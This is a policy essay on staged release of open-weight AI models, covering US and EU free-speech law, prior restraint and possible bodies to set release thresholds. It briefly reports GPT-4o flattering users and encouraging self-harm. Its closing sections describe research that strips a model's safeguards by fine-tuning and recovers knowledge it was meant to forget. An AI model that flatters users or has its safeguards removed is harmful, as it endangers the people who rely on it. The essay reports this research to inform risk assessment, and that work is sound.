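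Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its encryption rules before they could. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional. Neither court ruled on object code, the form of a program that machines run, which resembles weights more closely than source code does. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reads Bernstein as denying protection to object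 code, but the panel expressly left that question open.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but probably not the weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable languages and discuss them with each other. Nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and they are used to operate a machine, not to communicate with people. Rozenshtein (2024) draws the same line between source code and weights in *There Is No First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

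The Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct also favours regulators. The test is whether somebody intends to convey a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 defence of California's SB 1047, argues that weights meet neither condition. No human writes them, and leading experts needed months even to begin working out what happens inside a medium-sized model.

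The opposing case, also published in Lawfare, is that language models are models of expressive activity, or "pure speech", so a law restricting them should have to meet the strictest constitutional test. Developers can add that they choose the training data and shape how the model talks. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined that opinion, asked in a separate opinion whether the same holds when the company leaves the choices to an AI system.

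Users might have a claim of their own. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post, regardless of what rights the foreign senders had. People who want to download a model could argue that they have a similar right to receive what it produces. Peter Salib, a law professor, replies that AI outputs are not protected speech. He accepts that the First Amendment protects tools that help people speak, such as loudspeakers, but less strongly than it protects speech itself.

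The argument against protection is strong if a court looks only at the file of numbers, but weaker if it also looks at why some people share the file. A researcher who publishes a small model so that colleagues can check a result is communicating with them, much as Bernstein was, even if nobody reads the numbers directly. A court could therefore protect some releases of weights and not others.

A court could also avoid deciding whether weights are speech. When the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing a sale of TikTok in January 2025, it assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, and found that the law passed the relevant test. Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that legislators build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them. The CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, gave the government similar advice about open models. The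 free-market Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) went further and treated the First Amendment as a limit on the government's power to restrict their publication.

### Prior restraint or safety rule

Courts are most hostile to direct orders not to publish. In 1971 the government held up the New York Times's articles on the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, for about two weeks before the Supreme Court ended the ban. Lawyers usually take the test from a concurring opinion in that case, which would require the government to prove that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

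The government has met that standard at least once. In 1979 a federal judge stopped The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. About six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case. If judges applied the same test to weights, a general duty to stage releases would almost certainly fail, because officials would usually be predicting that unknown people might later misuse a model.

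Mark and Scher think a requirement to get approval before an open release is better classed as an administrative prior restraint, like a permit for a parade or a licence to show a film. Courts allow these if the procedure is fair. Although Mark and Scher think weights are probably not speech, they advise legislators to assume a high level of protection so that a law survives if that view is wrong.

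The government would prefer to call a staging duty a safety rule, because the duty would then have to pass only intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the rule must serve an important public interest unrelated to suppressing expression and be no broader than that interest requires. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* compares limits on releasing dangerous models to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

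The best precedent for the government may be Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001). A hacker magazine had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A staging duty could rest on the same reasoning and would be milder, since the order in Corley had no end date.

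A staging duty also leaves the public another way to use the model, which helps the government defend it under intermediate scrutiny. During the hosted stage, people can still query the model, and the developer can publish papers, code and test results. But hosted access isn't enough for researchers who need the weights, and developers would have to pay for hosting before they could publish. Meta could easily afford this. The two Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 on donated computing might not have been able to, and a court might well ask why they should have to run a public service before sharing their work.

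The way officials test models could push a court back towards a stricter standard. Suppose a model fails a test because it writes good instructions for making a pathogen. The government would say it was regulating a dangerous capability, while the developer would say it was suppressing text because of its subject. Mark and Scher think a court could accept either argument. If it sided with the developer, the rule would face strict scrutiny and would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

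They think a licensing law could pass even that, and rely on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. So the government's interest in preventing a harm can be compelling even if the harm is not imminent. However, the ban covered only work done for or with named groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently. Publishing weights for everyone looks more like independent speech.

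A delay rule would also be difficult to tailor. If equally capable models were already online, holding back American weights would restrict publication without clearly making anyone safer. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### The Freedman safeguards

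Maryland once required every film to go to a board of censors before anyone showed it. Ronald Freedman, who managed a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it and was convicted, although the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because of the state's review procedure. It held that a censor may delay a film only for a short, fixed period before a court reviews the case, that the court must decide promptly, and that the censor must start the court case and prove that the film is unprotected. Other cases require officials to follow clear criteria, which the Court described in 1969 as "narrow, objective, and definite standards".

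Later rulings specified how long a "short" delay could be and relaxed some of the requirements. In a 1971 case about obscene photographs, the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days after a seizure to go to court, and gave the court hearing the case 60 days to decide. In 2002 it held that a permit system for large events in Chicago's parks didn't need the full Freedman procedure, because the system didn't regulate what people said there. The park authority still needed adequate standards, and it had at most 28 days to decide.

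The Bernstein panel applied Freedman to the export rules for software. The rules required officials to decide on a licence or refer the application to the president within 90 days, but set no time limit after a referral. They also offered no meaningful court review and let officials refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security. If weights are speech, a rule that required a licence to publish them and had the same flaws would be vulnerable.

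| Safeguard | Fixed delay | Evidence-gated advancement |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | The law must say which models have to wait | The law must also publish the advancement test |
| A short, fixed limit | The waiting period supplies it | Officials need a deadline, and the developer may publish if they miss it |
| Prompt court review | Needed for disputes over coverage | Needed for every refusal |
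| Burden on the government | To justify the waiting period in general | To justify holding back each particular model |

With a fixed delay, no official reads the evidence and decides who may publish, so there is less room for favouritism or censorship. In 1995 the Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule that made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims to offer their services. But that rule covered advertising, which gets weaker protection, and the Court still upheld it by only five votes to four. A fixed delay also applies to harmless models, so the government would have to justify delaying them all. That would be easier if the law covered only models above a high threshold.

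Evidence-gated advancement delays fewer harmless models but gives officials more discretion. The hardest question is who bears the burden of proof. Safety regulators often require a company to prove that its product is safe, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new medicines, but Freedman v. Maryland puts the burden on the government when it seeks to restrain speech before publication. A statute could address this by requiring the developer to run specified tests and hand over the results, and then requiring the government to show why those results justify a delay.

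The fuller amendment to the FRONTIER Act, with its 45 days' notice and renewable 90-day postponements, would meet part of the Freedman standard, because the developer could publish if the government did not respond. But it would also need a route to court with its own deadlines, and a limit on renewals. If Congress added the 14 and 60 days from the 1971 case to the 45 days' notice, a disputed model would wait at most 119 days from the report to a court ruling. Congress would also need a firmer test than whether the benefits outweigh the risks, since two honest officials could disagree about that on the same evidence. A judge could more easily review a decision based on a published list of capabilities, with a score for each.

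Secrecy would also cause problems, because a developer can't contest a failing score on a classified benchmark without learning something about the benchmark. Judges could examine the tasks privately, and lawyers with security clearances could argue about them, but the procedure would have to be public. Conner noted that the administration's voluntary framework was still unpublished in October, so a compulsory scheme that copied it would probably fail the requirement for clear standards.

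### Why Congress would have to act

A federal agency also needs legal authority to impose a wait. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. A general rule on releasing frontier models would surely count as such a matter. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

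The Commerce Department's June 2026 export controls on Anthropic show how far officials can stretch an existing law. The department's letter to Anthropic cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but barred foreign nationals of every country. The department also cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technology. In *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Harvard Law Review doubts that either covers hosted access, because someone who sends a prompt never sees the weights and so may not receive any technology.

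Export law fits the publication of weights better than other steps in a staged release, because publication hands over the technology itself, but it still fits badly. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and a developer could argue that posting the weights puts them in that category. If the government compared weights to object code to avoid a First Amendment challenge, it would also weaken its export case, because the rule on releasing technology to foreign nationals inside the United States excludes object code. The Biden administration had planned a separate export category for weights, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

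The president's emergency economic powers are no stronger a basis, because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials". Legion Legaltech, a customer, made that argument when it sued over the Anthropic order on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic was not a party to the case. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

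A new statute would give an agency the authority to delay publication, but Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress could therefore write the waiting periods, the burden of proof and the route to court into the statute, and leave the agency to update only the technical thresholds.

### What courts decided in 2026

The main AI rulings of 2026 concerned how the government treated Anthropic, not whether weights are speech. In August, a federal judge found that the Trump administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons for excluding Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit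 Against DOD*.

These cases still matter for staged release. Officials who delayed a model because its developer had criticised them would be punishing the developer's own speech, whether or not the weights were also speech. But the appeals court's ruling suggests that some judges will defer heavily to the government when it cites national security.

A direct answer will require a developer or user willing to sue over weights. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, calling in June for people outside the laboratories to look for good test cases. No compulsory delay is in force yet, so they have nothing to challenge.

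### Proportionality in European law

European courts would spend less time on whether weights are speech, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business as well as freedom of expression. A developer could therefore challenge a delay even if weights are not speech. The courts would mainly ask whether the delay is proportionate, which means that it serves a legitimate aim, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the burden is reasonable for what it achieves.

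European courts do not presume that prior restraints are unlawful, but they examine them closely. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights, whose case law guides EU courts on free expression, ruled on British orders that stopped newspapers from printing extracts from Spycatcher, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The court called news "a perishable commodity" that even a short delay can make worthless. It found the orders justified until the book was published in the United States, but not afterwards. A European developer could cite the finding on the later period if comparable weights were already online.

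EU law also gives authorities more room to act on incomplete evidence. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice upheld an export ban on British beef during the BSE crisis, ruling that institutions may act against a health risk before they know its full extent. A developer can challenge a European Commission order in court, but the order normally stays in force during the case, so a slow case disadvantages the developer. A rule that makes each stage of release depend on evidence would also be easier to justify as proportionate than a uniform wait, because it would hold back only the models that give officials a reason for concern.

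## Who would draw the stage boundaries

Courts in the United States and Europe would be more willing to accept a delay that follows clear criteria, so someone has to set the stage boundary, the rule that determines which models must stop at a given step. Someone also has to decide which side of the boundary a particular model falls on. A legislature can vote on a general rule but can't test a model, while a laboratory that tests models well has no mandate to decide how much risk a country should accept.

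Six kinds of body could do one or both jobs. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High | High | Low | Low |
| Legislature | Low | Low | Mixed, since companies lobby it | High |
| Commerce Department with its testing centre, CAISI | Fairly high | High in an emergency, lower for general rules | Separate from developers, but exposed to the president | Good if courts can review its decisions |
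| Licensed private verifiers | High | Fairly high | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Low unless an agency supervises them |
| Independent release board | Depends on its members | Medium | High if members have secure terms | Medium |
| International body | Fairly high | Low | High towards any one company | Low |

### Developers and legislatures

Developers now set most stage boundaries themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A legislature would struggle to revise a law that often, but the same flexibility lets a company loosen its rules within weeks.

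Companies also don't have to agree with each other on stage boundaries. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. They concede that those benchmarks didn't measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was equally risky, but it does show that nobody was holding the two companies to the same standard.

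The best argument for leaving developers a large role is that they know the most. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, describes a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. A company could also bind itself through an internal board that reviews individual releases, as *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests. The paper warns that the board's effect depends on its members' expertise and resources and on whether its decisions are binding. Such a board could restrain its own company, but companies that need restraining are less likely to set one up.

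Legislatures have the opposite strengths. Voters can remove the people who drew the line, but those people probably can't say which models are dangerous, and they may need years to correct a mistake. The July text of the FRONTIER Act draws two lines. The first sets how many casualties or how much damage counts as a catastrophe. This is a political judgement about which harms justify intervention, and Congress is the right body to make it. Anthropic used the same figures in a confidential draft bill, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The second line, 10²⁶ training operations, is a technical guess about which models could cause such harm, and it can go out of date even if Congress's political judgement stays the same.

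### An agency with a testing centre

In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their models and publish the findings, and that a government agency have the power to intervene when those findings are bad. In the United States, the Commerce Department is the obvious candidate because CAISI, which is part of the department, already tests models.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also give public testing bodies the central technical role. They want AI safety institutes, CAISI's counterparts abroad, to write the risk thresholds and testing methods, and governments to enforce them. They recommend the "safety case" developed by the UK's institute, in which a developer makes a precise claim about safety, supplies evidence and explains how the evidence supports the claim. They would eventually like formal global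 standards, through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, but think that process is too slow to wait for.

They also want specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure to work with the institutes continuously. The institutes could partner with intelligence agencies, use classified data in their tests, and turn the results into guidance that reveals no vulnerabilities. This would suit the American review, where the benchmark is classified and the procedure has so far been secret too.

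Experts can still disagree about where the line should go. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the RAND Corporation. Both concluded that AI could not yet automate the making of a biological threat. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised biology software, while RAND looked at general language models and was far more alarmed. An institute that followed the National Academies report might only monitor new models, while one that followed RAND's might hold some back.

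The more serious objection is political, and the obvious example is the Commerce Department's quick reversal over Anthropic's models in June 2026. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile, and R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) reported similar complaints from two free-market policy analysts. Supporters of an agency can reply that the department improvised because Congress had given it no procedure. Published criteria, deadlines and court review would prevent much of what went wrong, but they would not protect an official whom the president can dismiss for setting an inconvenient boundary.

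### Private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would have the government license private organisations to assess the largest developers. California has already enacted a certification scheme for independent AI auditors, but its full registry is not due until 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Private verifiers can pay more and hire faster than a government laboratory, but they may depend on the companies they assess for access, information and income.

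METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help competitors, which is plausible. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't check those conclusions without the best evidence for them.

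A law could solve much of this by giving the regulator the unredacted version. It could also stop developers from shopping for lenient verifiers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommends that governments consider compulsory audits because a developer that chooses who gets access can favour auditors who are less likely to embarrass it. An agency could remove most of the incentive for leniency by assigning the verifier and paying it from a levy on all large developers.

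Private verifiers should probably not have the final say, for both constitutional and practical reasons. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a telecoms subsidy scheme that a private company helped to run, largely because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions. Under a similar arrangement, a verifier could report that a model had crossed a boundary, and an official would then decide what to do.

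### The staged release board

The idea of an independent board comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report. It recommended that outsiders audit models during a staged release, and that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors choose who gets early access. A developer that chooses for itself may be accused of favouritism and of managing its own publicity. Auditors may also worry that they will lose access if they share unflattering results. Contract terms can create this worry, as when OpenAI required its GPT-2 partners to get its approval before publishing. The board would also pick people from many disciplines and sectors, who would try uses that the developer hadn't thought of.

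The board in the Stanford report chooses the testers but does not decide when a model moves to the next stage. A legislature could give it that power, but the report offers little support for doing so, because it concluded that the benefits of release outweighed the harm from people who could misuse a published model but not build one. That judgement concerned the models of 2021, which were much weaker than today's.

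Neutral experts are hard to find because AI companies employ or fund so many people in the field. The Stanford centre that wrote the report disclosed funding from Google and Microsoft, though it said the money was not directly related to the report. Fixed terms, a ban on owning shares in AI companies and a duty to step aside from certain cases would help, as they do for other regulators. The narrow version of the board needs less protection than the wide one. If it chooses the wrong researchers for one model, it can choose better ones for the next, whereas the wide version could not undo the publication of weights it had wrongly allowed.

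### MAIAM's tiers and an international body

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation, proposes that public bodies sort models into three tiers and control who may use each. Tier 1 is for learning and contains deliberately limited models that anyone may download. Tier 2 is for research and development, with weights that are open or restricted depending on the model. Tier 3 covers models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations may use and nobody may download freely.

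An assessor scores each model on four axes: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the domain where people will use it (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). Each axis points to a tier, and the model goes into the highest:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Because one high score is enough to place a model in a higher tier, a dangerous model is harder to miss, but false alarms are also more likely. Suppose each of the four axes independently had a 5% chance of placing a harmless Tier 2 model in Tier 3. The chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

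MAIAM classifies models but gives little detail on how a model moves between tiers. A model whose safeguards users can remove may go provisionally into the next tier up until its developer supplies better evidence. An old frontier model should also move down as newer ones overtake it, but this happens only if the assessor revises the criteria. A staging law based on MAIAM would have to add a timetable for those revisions.

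Toh and Jain consider letting developers assign the tiers, which is quick but leaves nobody to verify the result. They also consider having legislatures set fixed thresholds, which they call authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer independent evaluation bodies such as national safety institutes. Across borders, they want a standards body to publish the criteria, the evidence required and the conditions of access for the tiers, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes standards for internet protocols.

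The comparison with the IETF is weaker than it looks. Companies adopt internet standards voluntarily because equipment that doesn't follow them can't communicate with everyone else's. A developer that ignores an access tier doesn't lose compatibility, and may even gain users.

Özcan and colleagues suggest a more promising precedent, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its Scientific Advisory Board regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect compliance with the treaty. An AI equivalent could advise on thresholds and tests while each government still decided on releases. This partly answers the objection that international bodies are slow, since countries can agree on how to measure a model before they agree on what to do about it. Even agreeing on measurement would take work, because the institutes have different priorities. Singapore's, for instance, has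 concentrated more on particular applications of AI than on frontier risks.

No candidate is good at everything, so a law could divide the work among several. Congress could define the harms, CAISI could turn them into thresholds, verifiers could collect the evidence, and a Commerce official could make a decision, which the developer could challenge in court. A release board would be most useful at the researcher stage, and an international body would be most useful for keeping national tests comparable.

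### Four ways to write the boundary

**Training compute.** Legislators like to count operations because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, but the count is becoming a less reliable guide to ability. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year (an illustrative rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below a threshold that once covered it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that the laws assume that larger training runs produce the advances, while companies were turning to "reasoning", which uses more computing power each time the model answers. MAIAM therefore uses compute as "a floor, not a ceiling", so a large training run can put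 a model in a higher tier, but a model with a smaller run can still be placed there.

A boundary based on measured capability depends on tests, and testing has become less conclusive. METR, whose evaluations many people rely on, described capabilities as "harder to measure" in the title of a November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes models reaching the top of METR's test of how long a task they can complete. A test that a model has mastered can still prove that the model has crossed a line set at that level, but it can't prove that the model falls short of a more dangerous level, which a developer that wants to publish would need to show.

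Loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't run out in the same way. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss. Loss describes a model after its first phase of training and doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later phase that teaches it to write code or solve science problems. People who download weights usually get the model after both phases, so loss would be a poor boundary for publication.

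One possible rule would stop a model's release only if the model is clearly better than the best one whose weights are already public. This threshold would rise automatically as developers publish better models, and it matches the idea of marginal risk. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, has estimated that the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, a rule that stopped any model more than 0.3 units above the best open one would hold back about six months of progress.

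However, models with similar average scores can differ in a dangerous ability. R1 and Opus 4 looked comparable on a general index in 2025, so this rule would have let Anthropic publish Opus 4 although nobody had shown that R1 carried the same weapons risk. The comparison should therefore cover each dangerous ability separately. The line would also keep rising even if the open models had themselves become dangerous. That makes sense for a single release, which adds little risk, but the small increases from many releases can add up to a large increase in risk.

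A law could set the boundaries by developer size, since revenue and spending are easy to audit and large companies can afford the paperwork. But size doesn't measure what a model can do, and weights published by a small company are just as permanent as Meta's. Size works better combined with other criteria. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.

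### A frontier model below the line

The FRONTIER Act's July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year used less, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that many used "considerably less" and that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed the figures include reinforcement learning. Counting reinforcement learning would therefore not bring these models above the threshold. One commenter replied that the statement does not rule out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more, so the act might still cover the models that alarmed officials in June.

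Anthropic does not publish its weights, so this example uses an imaginary large company that does. The company used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that is better than any open one at finding software flaws. The table compares this model with an identical one from a small company, and with a large company's inefficient model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train but is weaker than models already online.

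| Boundary | Large company's strong model | Small company's identical model | Large company's inefficient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations (FRONTIER Act, California) | No | No | Yes |
| More than 10²⁵ operations (the EU's presumption of systemic risk) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10²⁵ operations and a large developer (Anthropic's proposal) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dangerous hacking ability | Yes, if the tests find it | Yes, if the tests find it | Probably not |
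| Clearly better than the best open model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer size alone | Yes | No | Yes |

The American threshold gives the wrong result in all three cases. It lets the company publish the strong model's weights without even a report, yet it applies to the model that adds nothing new. A threshold of 10²⁵ covers both strong models but also covers weaker ones.

The main objection to the lower threshold is the burden on smaller developers. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, made this argument on 30 November, saying that 10²⁵ operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison, because most of the year's Claude models used less than a tenth of Sacks's figure for leading models. But it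 supports his wider point that the threshold will cover more companies over time. In October he had written that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Covering more companies would matter less if crossing 10²⁵ only triggered a test, which the government could run free of charge for small companies. Developers would then have to delay release only if the test showed a dangerous ability beyond what open models already offered.

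### Changing the boundary without a new law

The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. California's law is more rigid because the legislature must pass any update to the definitions, though a state department has to recommend updates each year.

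Congress could let an agency change the threshold by regulation, after publishing a proposal and taking comments. It couldn't copy the European veto exactly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn an agency's decision without sending its own decision to the president to sign or veto. Congress could instead write a formula into the statute, such as a fixed margin above the best open-weight model. The threshold would then change without any official having to act, though whoever maintained the index used to compare models would have great influence.

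If one office held this power, it could examine a model before deciding where to set the threshold. It might lower the threshold to catch a company that had criticised the president, or raise it to spare a favoured one. The National Security Agency's classified benchmark carries the same risk, because outsiders could not tell whether the standard had changed between one company's model and the next.

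A statute could reduce this risk by having CAISI propose each change and a separate board approve it. It could also require published reasons and exempt models already under review. Because this procedure would be slow, officials could use a temporary order to deal with a single alarming model in an emergency, leaving the general boundary unchanged. Wrongly tightening the boundary delays a developer, so a tighter boundary could take effect quickly but lapse after a few months unless the board confirmed it. A looser boundary should wait for the board's approval, because a mistake may let out weights that nobody can recall.

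## What evidence could justify publishing weights

When a model is held at one stage, its developer needs to know what evidence would allow the model to advance to the next. Most of that evidence has to come from the stages before publication, and each stage provides only part of it. Hosted use shows what people do with the model while the developer runs it, but not what they could do with an altered copy, which anyone who downloads the weights can make.

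### What each stage can teach

Ordinary use exposes problems that testers miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to an earlier version after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and could not have withdrawn. People were downloading it more than three million times a month.

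The fullest staging proposal from an AI developer is Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026. It describes what each stage is for, and the table adds what each stage would leave unknown.

| Stage | What people can learn or do | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Early hosted access for defenders | Find weaknesses, repair systems and anticipate misuse | What attackers would try |
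| Hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders | Build defensive tools from the model | What people could do with training methods the service doesn't offer |
| Access to the model's internals for vetted safety researchers | Study how the safeguards fail and how capable the model is without them | How many people would go to that trouble |
| Monitored access for the public | See patterns of misuse and everyday failures | What people do when nobody is watching |

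The evidence from monitoring is also incomplete. If a filter blocks a request for help with a weapon, the developer learns that somebody asked, but not whether the answer would have worked. Monitoring would also miss a careful criminal who expects the weights in two months and waits for them.

Hosted fine-tuning comes closer to open release. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using it as a trial stage would usually not restrict customers' training data, so as to see realistic misuse. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data, but they would still know the developer could see it, so the trial would probably miss the most cautious of them.

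### Testing altered models

Worst-case testing fills part of this gap. Testers remove a model's safeguards, tune it for harmful tasks and measure what it can then do.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, showed how much ordinary testing can miss. They took a small version of Meta's Llama 3 and applied eight methods meant to make a model forget biology that could be used for weapons. They saved several versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways, five using only prompts and six changing the model's weights or internal activity.

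The test of the model's knowledge was a multiple-choice quiz on which guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 70%. The most successful forgetting method reduced this to 26%, about the same as guessing, and the best prompts raised it only to 28%. But altering the model raised it to as much as 66%. A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, when most of it was still there. The fine-tuning in these experiments took at most 16 training steps. Only one forgetting method kept the score below 40% when the model was altered, and it made the model's writing less fluent.

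Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompts on 64 of the 65 models. It matched or beat secret prompting methods from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. Fine-tuning is therefore a reasonably cautious way to estimate what future prompts might extract, even from a hosted model. However, all the models were derived from one small model, and the test was a quiz, which is much easier than making a weapon.

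As of March 2026 there was no standard procedure for testing how a model behaves after its weights are altered. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. *TamperBench* (2026) attempts to provide a common toolkit by running the same set of alterations on different models. It scores both their compliance with harmful requests and their general ability, since an alteration that wrecks a model poses little threat. Casper and colleagues found that no toolkit yet covers every important kind of alteration. Until one does, a developer can choose to test its model only against attacks it resists.

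### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before publishing, the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's safety framework, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

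Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all at OpenAI, describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make one version that almost never refused a request and others that they also trained in biology or hacking.

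The comparison model was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High". On four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1.

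Extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The model scored below o3 on puzzles from hacking competitions, and in five simulated networks every model tested scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but making them on a live system would attract attention.

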